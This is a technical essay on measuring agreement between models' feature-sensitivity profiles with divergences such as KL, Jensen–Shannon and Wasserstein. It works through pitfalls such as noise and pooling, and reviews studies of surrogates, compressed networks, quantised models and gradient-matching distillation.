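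A common way to avoid infinite values is to add a tiny constant to the shares, but the result then depends on the constant. Replacing the zero in R with one millionth gives a KL(P‖R) of about 2.3. Replacing it with 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the constant in the MIT Saliency Benchmark, gives 6.7.

That benchmark ranks models that predict where people look, rather than gradient maps, but the arithmetic is the same. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* describes an experiment on maps of where 39 people had looked in each of 300 photographs. Setting a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero produced maps with a KL of 2.55 from the originals, worse than the 2.09 of a uniform map, although their correlation with the originals was still 0.85. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023), which lists KL among its measures for explanation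 maps, also notes that KL penalises very sparse maps.

JS avoids this problem because M is zero only where both profiles are zero. The JS between P and R is 0.075. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) prefers JS to KL for feature importances because JS is symmetric and bounded.

The drawback of the upper bound is that JS is ln 2 for every pair of profiles without a common feature, even if one pair uses neighbouring pixels and another uses opposite corners of the image. KL, JS and the squared Hellinger distance are all f-divergences, and Rahman (2015) explains in *The f-Sensitivity Index* that an f-divergence with a finite maximum reaches it exactly when the two distributions don't overlap.

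### Wasserstein and the distance between features

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, can tell those pairs apart. It is the lowest cost of turning one profile into the other by moving shares between features:

W(P, Q) = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here Tᵢⱼ is the share that moves from feature i to feature j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between those features. The minimum is over every set of moves that turns P into Q. For the P and Q above, we need to move 0.1 from the first feature to the second, so the result is 0.1 × d₁₂. It is 0.1 if the features are 1 apart, and 1 if they are 10 apart.

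Pixels have a natural distance. If two models each depend on a single pixel, W is 1 when the two pixels are next to each other and 100 when they are 100 pixels apart, while JS is ln 2 in both cases. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) uses the earth mover's distance, along with KL, to compare explanation maps with maps known to be correct.

A table of ages, incomes and postcodes has no natural distance between its columns. Setting every distance to 1 avoids having to judge which columns are closer, but *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) notes that W then equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. So for most tables, the Wasserstein distance is worth using only if the researcher has a good reason to treat some features as closer than others.

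### Cosine similarity and rank correlation

Cosine similarity divides the sum of the products PᵢQᵢ by the product of the two profiles' lengths, so large shares dominate it. The profiles (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although a tenth of the sensitivity goes to a different feature. Their JS is 0.07, about ten times the value for P and Q.

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the features. Q's first two features are tied, which gives it a correlation of 0.87 with P. Changing Q to (0.401, 0.399, 0.2) would raise the correlation to 1, and changing it to (0.399, 0.401, 0.2) would lower the correlation to 0.5, but JS would hardly change in either case. Rank correlation is therefore unreliable when many features have nearly equal shares, as the unimportant pixels of an image often do.

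Even so, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, chose rank correlation to compare the maps of different networks. They first tried six measures, including the Wasserstein distance and rank correlation but not KL, on two tests. In the first, a bright spot moved across a small image, and the distance from the starting image had to grow as the spot moved away. In the second, the distance had to grow as they added noise. All six passed. They dropped the Wasserstein distance because it was slow to compute, and followed earlier work in using one minus the absolute value of the rank correlation.

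Taking the absolute value of the rank correlation is risky for unsigned maps. The profiles (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) have a rank correlation of −1, so their distance under this measure is zero, even though the first model's most important feature is the second model's least important.

Fel and colleagues explicitly rejected both KL and the Wasserstein distance, but for another purpose. They trained five networks on overlapping parts of a dataset and measured how far apart two networks' maps were for the same image. They then grouped the distances by whether both networks or only one had classified the image correctly. If explanations are consistent, the distances should be larger in the second group. KL can be high even when they are larger in the first. So can the Wasserstein distance, because it is the same whichever direction the shares move. Fel and colleagues therefore looked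 for the threshold that best separated smaller distances in the first group from larger ones in the second.

This was a good reason to reject both measures for comparing groups of distances, but it doesn't apply to feature profiles, because neither direction of difference between two models' profiles is the right one.

### Different models with the same normalised profile

The functions f, 10f and −f have the same normalised squared profile on any dataset. Multiplying a function by 10 multiplies every squared derivative by 100, but dividing by the sum removes that factor, and reversing the function's sign doesn't change the squares. If f accurately predicts house prices, 10f overestimates them tenfold. If f is the difference between two class scores, −f reverses every decision, yet its profile agrees perfectly with that of f.

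Reporting the sums of the profiles before normalisation would expose 10f but not −f. To detect both, we can go back to the signed gradients. Let a and b be the two models' gradients at the same input. Their cosine similarity over the whole dataset is

mean of (a·b) / √( mean of ‖a‖² × mean of ‖b‖² )

This gradient cosine is 1 between f and 10f, and −1 between f and −f, so the cosine and the sums together distinguish all three functions.

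### Different profiles with the same predictions

If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, a model that returns x₁ and a model that returns x₂ make identical predictions on the data. But their profiles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so JS has its maximum value of ln 2.

This is a false alarm if both thermometers will always work. But if one breaks, the models will give different answers, and comparing their predictions on the old data would not have shown this.

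A researcher who regards the two inputs as interchangeable can add their shares together before comparing the models. Another option is to use the Wasserstein distance, with dᵢⱼ equal to one minus the absolute correlation between features i and j. The distance between the two thermometers is then zero, and so is the distance between the two profiles.

### Divergence of averages and average of divergences

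Averaging can also hide a disagreement. Keep the data with x₁ = x₂, let the values be spread symmetrically around zero, and take two other models:

- A = max(x₁, 0) + min(x₂, 0)
- B = max(x₂, 0) + min(x₁, 0)

Both models return the value that the two features share, so their predictions on the data are identical. When that value is positive, the gradient is (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. When it is negative, the gradients are swapped. The models use different features at every data point, yet both have the profile (0.5, 0.5).

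The JS divergence between the profiles is 0. If we instead normalise the squared gradients at each input, compute the JS divergence there and average the results, we get ln 2. Computing the divergence after averaging shows whether two models depend on each feature to the same extent overall, while computing it at each input before averaging shows whether they depend on the same features for the same inputs.

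It might seem that the average of divergences is always the stricter of the two. That would be true if we normalised each map before averaging it into the profile, because JS is a convex function of the two distributions. But a squared profile is normalised only at the end, so inputs with steep gradients count for more. Suppose there are two inputs with these gradients:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
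| First input | (9, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Second input | (1, 3) | (3, 9) |

The two models' gradients point in the same direction at each input, so the average of the per-input divergences is 0. But C is steeper at the first input and D at the second, so their profiles are (0.82, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.82), with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.22.

Here are the results for all the pairs so far:

| Pair of models | JS of the profiles | Average JS per input | Gradient cosine |
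|---|---|---|---|
| f and 10f | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f and −f | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| x₁ and x₂, on data with x₁ = x₂ | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A and B, on the same data | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| C and D | 0.22 | 0 | 0.6 |

For photographs, the average of divergences is usually better, because the same pixel position can show different things in different pictures. Fel and colleagues compare maps only on the same image for a similar reason.

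### How noise creates false agreement

The gradients of deep networks are often noisy, and squaring prevents the noise from averaging out. If a derivative g has random noise with mean 0 and variance v that is unrelated to g, then

mean of (g + noise)² = mean of g² + v

The noise adds the same amount to every feature, which pushes any profile towards equal shares. For example, if two models have completely different squared profiles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), noise with a variance of 2 in each derivative turns these into (3, 2) and (2, 3), which normalise to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6).

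| Variance of the noise | First profile | Second profile | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.13 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.02 |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.001 |

These models have nothing in common apart from noise, even though a JS divergence of 0.02 looks like good agreement. More data would not help, since the averages in the table are already exact.

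Two nearly uniform profiles will resemble each other whatever the models do. Comparing each profile with a uniform one can help detect this. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* proposes the JS between a model's feature importances and equal shares as a measure of how concentrated the importances are. With a noise variance of 2, both profiles in the example have a JS of only 0.005 from equal shares.

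Low divergence is more convincing when the profiles are concentrated. *Regularization Learning Networks* (2018) trained ten copies of each model on data about gut bacteria and used JS to compare the copies' feature importances, which it computed from the weights rather than from gradients. Ordinary networks spread importance almost evenly over the features. Regularization learning networks concentrated it on far fewer, yet the JS between their copies was 48% lower, so flat profiles can't explain the agreement.

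Noise has the opposite effect on comparisons at single inputs, where it can make similar models look different. If two models have two features each and their gradients are only independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, their profiles are identical but the average JS per input is about 0.16. Noise also lowers the gradient cosine. Two models that both have a true gradient of (1, 0) everywhere have a cosine of 1 without noise and 0.2 with noise of variance 2. For the pair with nothing in common, the cosine stays at 0 because independent noise cancels in the products. So if the profiles agree but the gradient cosine is near 0, the cause may be noise or a real difference like that between A and B. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, may help distinguish the two, although it compares smoothed versions of the models.

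### When matching gradients imply matching functions

If two functions have the same gradient everywhere in an open, connected region, they differ only by a constant there. "Open" means that every point has some room around it in all directions, and "connected" means that the region is in one piece. Zhang, Barber and colleagues (2022) give a short proof in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*. The difference between the functions has zero gradient, so it is constant along any straight line inside the region, and therefore in a small ball around each point. For any chosen point, we can split the region into the points where the difference has the same value as at the chosen point and the points where it has another value. Both sets are open, and a connected region can't be split into two non-empty open sets. The first set contains the chosen point, so the second must be empty.

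ReLU networks have no gradient at the borders between their linear regions, so two networks' gradients can be compared only almost everywhere. For functions in general, equal gradients almost everywhere do not guarantee that the functions differ only by a constant. Roustant and colleagues mention the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. ReLU networks avoid this problem because they are continuous and piecewise linear, so adding up the slopes along a line recovers the whole change in output.

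If the region is in several separate pieces, the difference can be a different constant in each. Zhang and colleagues show that this is a serious problem for the Fisher divergence, which is half the mean squared distance between the gradients of two log-densities. In their example, both distributions mix the same two bell curves, centred at −5 and 5 with a standard deviation of 1. One gives the left curve a weight of 20%, the other 80%. The gradients differ only around 0, where there is almost no data, so the divergence is close to zero. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that matching higher-order derivatives as well doesn't solve the problem.

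The same could happen with a classifier if its data form separate clusters. A surrogate could have the correct gradients on every photograph but give scores that are 5 too high for all the photographs in one cluster, and so misclassify many of them.

Gradients that nearly match give a weaker guarantee. For independent standard normal inputs, the Poincaré inequality leads to

variance of (f − g) ≤ mean of ‖∇f − ∇g‖²

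This follows from applying the upper bound on the total Sobol indices to f − g and summing over the features, since the total indices add up to at least 1. If the mean squared gap between the gradients is 0.01, the difference between the outputs has a standard deviation of at most 0.1. Other input distributions need a different constant on the right, and for some no constant works. Roustant and colleagues give the example of a uniform distribution on the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, where a function can be 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second with no slope on either. No constant works for some heavy-tailed distributions either (*On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, 2024).

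All these results require the gradients to match at each input, including their signs. Two models can have identical profiles without meeting this requirement. For example, the functions x and −x have equal profiles, but for a standard normal input, the mean squared gap between their gradients and the variance of the difference between their outputs are both 4. A low divergence between profiles therefore doesn't limit how far apart two models' predictions can be, so prediction fidelity has to be measured separately.

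## Using profile agreement to judge surrogates and compressed models

People usually trust a surrogate or compressed model because its predictions match the original's. Comparing sensitivity maps as well can show whether the two models respond to the same parts of the input. If they don't, a surrogate's explanations may not apply to the original, and a small network that replaces a large one may react differently when the inputs change.

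Few published studies compare averaged gradient profiles. Most compare other attribution maps, such as Grad-CAM or occlusion maps, image by image. These studies can show whether similar predictions come with similar maps, but they test the divergence between profiles only indirectly.

### Surrogates of physical simulations

When the original model is a known formula, researchers can calculate its profile exactly. Chaurasiya and Gu (2026), in *Polynomial neural surrogates for designing photonic quantum experiments*, had such a case. They trained networks to imitate PyTheus, a simulator that computes the quantum state of several photons from the weights of a graph that describes the experiment. With four photons, the graph has 24 weights and the state has 16 amplitudes. One of the amplitudes is

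w₀₁w₂₃ + w₀₂w₁₃ + w₀₃w₁₂

Its derivative with respect to w₀₁ is w₂₃, and its derivatives with respect to the 18 weights that don't appear are zero.

Chaurasiya and Gu used plain input gradients. They averaged the absolute derivatives over 1,000 random graphs to get one absolute profile per amplitude. They then compared the surrogate's profiles with the exact ones. The Pearson correlation was above 0.99999 for systems of four, six and eight photons, and the average difference between corresponding entries was at most about 0.00001.

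To get a high correlation in the four-photon system, a surrogate mainly has to find the right six weights for each amplitude. The weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so each relevant derivative has an average absolute value of about 0.5. The formula w₀₁w₀₂ + w₀₃w₁₂ + w₁₃w₂₃ pairs the same six weights differently and would predict badly, but it has the same expected profile. Only the surrogate's low prediction error, below 0.000001 on average, rules out such a mistake.

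In this case, accurate predictions also come close to guaranteeing accurate gradients. The four-photon surrogate and the simulator are both quadratic functions of their inputs, and Markov's inequality for polynomials limits how much their derivatives can differ. If two quadratics differ by at most 0.001 between −1 and 1, their derivatives differ by at most 0.004 there. For the eight-photon system, where the functions are of degree four, the factor is 16 instead of 4. An ordinary deep network has no such limit, so the result doesn't tell us what to expect from surrogates in general.

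Chaurasiya and Gu also ran 9,000 searches that followed the surrogate's gradient to find graphs that produce a chosen state. When tested in the original simulator, the resulting designs came very close to their targets. This is a useful test because it depends on the direction of the gradient at each step, which an average of absolute values does not capture.

Weather forecasting allows a similar comparison, but there is no exact answer to check against. Physics-based forecast models often come with an adjoint, a program that computes the model's derivatives by working backwards, much like backpropagation. Higgs and colleagues use the adjoint of a physics-based model and the input gradients of an AI model to show how the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay depends on earlier humidity, temperature and wind. They describe a close correspondence between the two, although the AI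 model's maps are smoother. The physics-based model only approximates the atmosphere, so a difference between the maps doesn't show which model is wrong. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) also assesses a model's sensitivities separately from its forecasts.

### The same answers with different maps

Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, came closer to the normalised comparison with a divergence, but used relevance maps instead of gradients. They studied image classifiers whose explanations come from comparing each picture with stored examples, or prototypes. Their method, KMEx, converts an existing network. It keeps the layers that turn a picture into an internal list of numbers, clusters the training pictures within each class, and assigns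 a new picture to the class of the nearest cluster centre. The older method, ProtoPNet, trains a model with prototypes built in.

For each of 100 test pictures, Gautam and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to compute one map for the new model and one for the ordinary ResNet-34. They took the largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel, divided each map by its sum, and computed the divergence KL(new model‖ResNet-34). They then averaged the 100 divergences.

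| Dataset | Accuracy of original, KMEx, ProtoPNet | KL, KMEx | KL, ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4%, 99.4%, 99.4% | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6%, 85.3%, 84.9% | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| STL-10 | 91.8%, 91.9%, 88.1% | 0.46 | 2.60 |
| CelebA | 98.5%, 98.3%, 98.1% | 0.72 | 4.79 |

The MNIST row shows most clearly what maps can add. All three models are 99.4% accurate, so any two must give the same answer on at least 98.8% of the test digits. Yet ProtoPNet's maps are much further from the original model's than KMEx's are.

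A KL of 4.79 means that a pixel's share of the new model's map is on average about 120 times its share of the original's map, using a geometric average weighted by the new map. For a KL of 0.13, the factor is 1.14. But near-zero values in the original's map can inflate KL in this direction, so the CelebA figure may exaggerate how different the maps look.

KMEx scores well largely because it shares nearly all its weights with the original. ProtoPNet's poor result could come from its prototypes or from having been trained separately. To tell these apart, one would need the KL between two ordinary ResNet-34s from different training runs.

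### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers often study an open language model, whose weights they can inspect, hoping that what they learn applies to a closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They distinguished three kinds of fidelity: whether two models make similar predictions, whether those predictions depend on the same parts of the text, and whether the models' internal responses are similar.

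Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. The prediction was the log-odds, which is the log probability of one answer minus that of the other. They computed each sentence's attribution by removing it and recording how much the log-odds fell. These maps therefore measure the effect of deleting text, not an input gradient, and can be computed for any closed model whose output probabilities are available.

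Chlenski and colleagues pooled the values from all the questions and computed r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. They could not meaningfully average each sentence's effect into a global profile because every passage has different sentences. Across all pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. The median for attributions fell to 0.168 when they removed single words instead of sentences.

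Much of the gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on attributions comes from pooling questions whose answer is yes with those whose answer is no, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the models agree on the answers but not on the reasons. Suppose two models both give log-odds of about 5 when the answer is yes and −5 when it is no, with independent random variation of standard deviation 2. The pooled r² is then 0.74, although the models' log-odds are unrelated within either group. Pooling doesn't raise agreement on attributions in this way, because each attribution is the difference between two log-odds values for the same question, and the subtraction removes whatever the two have in common.

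Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by their correct answer to check this.

| Questions | r² of predictions | r² of attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer true, both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer false, both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly disappears within each answer and reverses when both models are correct. The last two rows need some caution because keeping only correct answers restricts the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower their r². Still, an r² of about 0.45 is low for using one model's explanations for another, however well their predictions agree.

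Similarity inside the models was an even worse guide. Attention weights, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others, had a median r² of 0.904 between open models, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (r² of 0.002). The models also agreed well on the size of the internal change after deleting a sentence (0.843), but poorly on how closely that change aligned with the direction that separates the two answers (0.201). A change that isn't aligned with that direction hardly affects the prediction.

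Surrogates work well on some questions, which the average doesn't show. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o and selected the third of questions on which a single segment most strongly supported Qwen's answer. On these, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for picking a sentence at random and 63% for picking by word overlap. On the other questions, Qwen succeeded only 47% of the time. Selecting the questions on which Qwen was most confident didn't help, so a surrogate's high confidence is a poor reason to trust that its explanation carries over to the target model.

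### Compressed and private copies

In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) found large changes in the maps of compressed networks, even though a compressed copy starts from the original network. They compressed VGG-16 by pruning, which removes weights, and by distillation, which trains a smaller network to match the original's outputs. Their maps came mainly from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients with respect to internal feature maps rather than the input. They compared the maps image by image with cosine similarity, using only images that the network classified correctly.

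| Network | Mean average precision | Cosine similarity to original's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.8 | 1 |
| Pruned, 97% of weights removed | 87.4 | 0.79 |
| Student, half the channels | 83.8 | 0.71 |
| Student, a quarter of the channels | 81.3 | 0.65 |
| Student, an eighth of the channels | 76.9 | 0.56 |

Park and colleagues present this as a case in which maps get worse but predictions don't, and that is true of the selected images, which the small networks still labeled correctly. Over the whole dataset, though, predictions also got worse, and the networks with the worst maps were the least accurate. The study is therefore good evidence that a correct prediction doesn't guarantee an unchanged map, but weaker evidence that maps reveal damage that accuracy would miss.

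Quantisation, a gentler form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, quantised five image classifiers without retraining them and compared maps image by image. They used Grad-CAM and LIME, neither of which gives an input gradient. The table shows the average Pearson correlation with the full-precision network's maps.

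| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG-19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Rabbi and colleagues report that EfficientNet-B0 remained competitive in accuracy at 8 bits, so here the maps do show something that accuracy did not. The result also depends heavily on the kind of map. The 8-bit MobileNetV2 looks like a fairly faithful copy under Grad-CAM but like a different model under LIME. LIME uses randomly altered copies of a picture, so part of the disagreement between its maps could be sampling noise. Running LIME twice on the unquantised network, with different random alterations, would measure that noise.

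Language models can show the same pattern internally. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports that a 6-bit model predicted text slightly better than the original on one test, although only 51.3% of its active internal features survived. These features are patterns in the model's activations, so the figure doesn't directly measure which words the model depends on.

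Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, used plain input gradients alongside SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and Grad-SHAP. They compared ordinary chest X-ray classifiers with private versions of the same networks. Private training limits how much any one patient's data can affect the weights and adds random noise to each update. For every X-ray on which both versions predicted the same class, they compared the two maps, then averaged the results.

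Manna and Sett first checked how often the two maps gave a pixel opposite signs. For integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP this happened for more than 45% of pixels, close to the 50% expected if the signs were unrelated. The plain gradient passed only because the study took absolute values, which can't differ in sign. For the methods that passed, they then computed Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares the order of every pair of pixels. The average tau never exceeded 0.32 for any network, disease class or level of privacy. At 0.32, the two maps order 66% of pixel pairs the same way.

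Most private networks were almost as accurate as the originals, so the maps again differ more than accuracy does. However, the reported agreement between predictions was above 0.50 in only about 70% of cases, which is puzzling given how accurate the networks were. The ordinary networks were at least 93% accurate on every class, so a private network with equal accuracy would have to agree with its original on at least 86% of X-rays. The two figures are consistent only if the agreement score is something other than a simple percentage, such as a score that corrects for chance. Noise in the private training may also not be the only reason for the low rank correlations, since two ordinary training runs can produce different maps.

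A derived model's maps can also improve by some standards. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 and computed input gradients and integrated gradients. Accuracy was 84.2% before pruning and 84.0% with 70% of the weights removed. Maps from the pruned networks were more concentrated. The plain gradient also got better at identifying pixels whose removal lowered the network's accuracy, and was best at 20% pruning. Integrated gradients improved only with heavier pruning.

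Suwal and colleagues scored each network's maps separately and didn't measure whether the pruned and original networks highlighted the same pixels. Their pruning method also resets the remaining weights to their starting values and retrains them, so each pruned network is partly a new model. Their finding is compatible with Park and colleagues' result, because a map can describe a pruned network well and still look nothing like the original network's map. That mismatch is acceptable to an engineer who only needs to explain the pruned network, but not to one who plans to reuse explanations or safety checks from the original.

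### What counts as low agreement

Unrelated maps can score above zero, which makes many of these figures hard to judge. Suppose we take the brightest 20% of pixels in each of two maps and divide the number of pixels in both selections by the number in at least one. On average, two random selections share 4% of all pixels and together cover 36%, which gives a score of about 0.11. Unrelated maps without negative values can score even higher on cosine similarity. If the values in both maps follow the same distribution, their cosine similarity is about the square of the mean value divided by the mean of the squared values. This is 0.5 for exponentially distributed values, and lower for maps with many zeros.

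| Comparison | Reported value | Unrelated maps |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit EfficientNet-B0, LIME, overlap of top 20% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Smallest student of VGG-16, Grad-CAM, cosine similarity | 0.56 | about 0.5 if exponential |
| Language models, sentence removal, r² | 0.45 | 0.18 after shuffling |

By this standard, the quantised EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps are almost unrelated to the original's. Chlenski and colleagues obtained the figure of 0.18 for language models by shuffling the attributions. A completely random shuffle would give an r² near zero, so theirs must have preserved some structure. They also estimated an upper limit of at least 0.913 by repeating the measurement.

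A divergence can also make different maps look similar, as it did with the noisy profiles in the previous section. Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, compared standard CLIP, a model that links images and text, with four adversarially trained versions. For each version, they trained a decoder to turn a person's brain scan into the model's internal description of the picture the person was viewing. They made the maps by occlusion, covering part of the picture and measuring how much worse it then matched the decoder's output.

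Bok and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence only to pick out pictures with very different maps, and used other measures to report agreement. The average rank correlation between standard and robust versions ranged from 0.25 to 0.43, depending on the person and the version. The overlap between the brightest 1% of pixels was 0.03 to 0.09, which is small but higher than the 0.005 expected from random selections.

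Their figures imply that an average JS would also have been low, which would have suggested good agreement. All the maps were nearly uniform, with about 99% of the maximum entropy. The JS between two maps can't exceed the average of their KL divergences from a uniform map. For maps of 224 by 224 pixels, this limits the average JS to about 0.12, compared with a possible maximum of 0.69.

The models in this study also performed differently. The decoder identified the right picture 20% of the time with the standard version and 27% to 33% of the time with the robust versions. The low map agreement therefore doesn't show that models can make similar predictions for different reasons.

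### Training a student to match the gradients

If matching outputs leaves the gradients free to differ, an obvious remedy is to train the student on both. Sobolev training does this by adding a second term to the loss. With a teacher t and a student s, the loss is

mean of (s(x) − t(x))² + λ × ‖∇s(x) − ∇t(x)‖²

where λ sets the weight of the gradients. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values.

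Suppose the teacher computes x² and the training inputs are 0 and 1. A student that computes x gives the correct output at both, so training on outputs alone would not change it. But the teacher's slopes are 0 and 2 and the student's are both 1, so the gradient term is 1 at each input. With d features, each training example supplies d derivatives as well as the output, which is especially useful when examples are hard to generate.

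Jacobian matching extends the idea to several outputs by training the student to match the teacher's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every feature. Computing the Jacobian takes one backward pass per output, which is slow for a classifier with 1,000 classes. Matching the gradients of only a few outputs, or of random combinations of them, takes less computation. Log-probabilities are again a better choice than scores.

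Training on noisy inputs has a similar effect without any explicit gradients. Let D(x) = s(x) − t(x) be the student's error, and add Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to each feature. For small noise, D(x + ε) is about D(x) + ε·∇D(x), so

mean of D(x + ε)² ≈ D(x)² + σ² × ‖∇D(x)‖²

if we ignore curvature. This is the Sobolev loss with λ = σ². The teacher has to label the noisy copies itself, because reusing its answers for the clean inputs would teach the student to ignore the noise.

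Ordinary distillation instead matches the output probabilities, usually with KL divergence. According to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), a small KL divergence doesn't significantly limit how far apart the teacher's and student's internal representations can be, whereas a small distance between their logits does. Some methods therefore add a term for internal agreement. *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients* (2025), for example, penalises the squared difference between attention maps computed from middle-layer activations, which isn't Jacobian matching.

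Park and colleagues added a training term for matching the teacher's Grad-CAM maps. For their smallest student, this raised the cosine similarity to the teacher's maps from 0.56 to 0.84 and the mean average precision from 76.9 to 80.9. The higher similarity is weaker evidence of fidelity than it would be for a student trained only on outputs, because the training optimised the maps directly. A student can learn to produce the right Grad-CAM map in its last convolutional layer while still depending on different details of the picture than the teacher does.

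One way to check is with maps that were not used in training. Park and colleagues did this by measuring how often a map's brightest point fell inside the labelled object.

| Map | Teacher | Ordinary student | Student trained on Grad-CAM | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 80.2% | 67.3% | 79.1% | 92% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 65.5% | 53.4% | 64.1% | 88% |
| Relative attributing propagation | 69.5% | 56.9% | 65.7% | 70% |
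| Excitation backpropagation | 74.8% | 66.3% | 71.2% | 58% |

The other three maps improved too, so the student didn't merely learn to imitate Grad-CAM. But they all recovered less than Grad-CAM, the map used in training. On a second measure, the overlap between the map and the object's outline, Grad-CAM recovered 93% of the loss and the others between 50% and 77%. Judging the student by Grad-CAM alone would have overestimated the improvement. Both measures concern the object's location, and the figures for the other three maps don't directly compare the student's map with the teacher's.

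If a student trained on its teacher's input gradients also matches them on new inputs, the two models respond alike to very small changes in those inputs. This holds however the student learned to match them, but the training weakens the evidence that the models also respond alike to larger changes or unfamiliar inputs. The direct test is to make such changes, for example by removing a feature or covering part of a picture, and compare the two models' predictions.

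### Fidelity to the model and to the data

A surrogate that matches the original perfectly also copies its mistakes. If a network recognises pneumonia partly by a hospital's mark in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful surrogate should depend on the mark too, even though the mark has nothing to do with the disease. A low divergence between their profiles is then the correct result.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured how much the two kinds of fidelity can differ, using predictions rather than maps. He trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions and an ordinary linear model directly to the costs. He measured fit with R², the share of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect predictions.

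| Model | R² for the network's predictions | R² for the actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear model trained on the data | not reported | 0.78 |

The surrogate reproduces most of the network's behaviour, but predicts costs worse than a linear model fitted without using the network. The direction of this result is expected, because least squares gives the highest R² of any linear model, including any linear surrogate, on the data it is fitted to.

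The size of the gap is harder to explain. If the surrogate were also the best linear fit to the network on the same data, the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 would have to come from the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. Removing that part would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Training would rarely leave such a large and simple error, so some of the gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate or split the data.

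His second experiment doesn't depend on this. He trained a network on Californian house prices in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it and its linear surrogate on other incomes. The surrogate's fidelity, measured as R² for the network's predictions, was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the top 10%. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error in predicting actual prices was 0.199 larger than the network's. In the top 10% it was 0.086 smaller, because the network had become much less accurate. Since fidelity stayed almost the same, only a comparison with actual prices could have revealed that the surrogate had become the more accurate model.

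## How much profiles differ between equally accurate models

A divergence between two models' profiles is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a network and its compressed copy is 0.02. If retraining the original from new random starting weights also moves its profile by 0.02, the compressed copy is as close to the original as a retrained network would be. But if retraining moves the profile by only 0.001, compression has changed what the network responds to.

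### Split-half reproducibility in brain imaging

Brain researchers have long needed such a baseline, because nobody knows what the correct brain map looks like. Strother, Anderson and colleagues (2002), in *The Quantitative Evaluation of Functional Neuroimaging Experiments*, proposed measuring how well a map repeats. Their method is called NPAIRS, for "nonparametric prediction, activation, influence, and reproducibility resampling". They tried it on 12 sets of PET scans of people doing motor tasks, with eight people in each set. For a classifier with a sensitivity map, it works like this:

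1. Split the subjects into two equal groups and train a model on each.
2. Test each model on the other group and average the two accuracies.
3. Compute a squared sensitivity map from each model and correlate the two maps across voxels. This correlation is the reproducibility.
4. Repeat with other splits and average the results.

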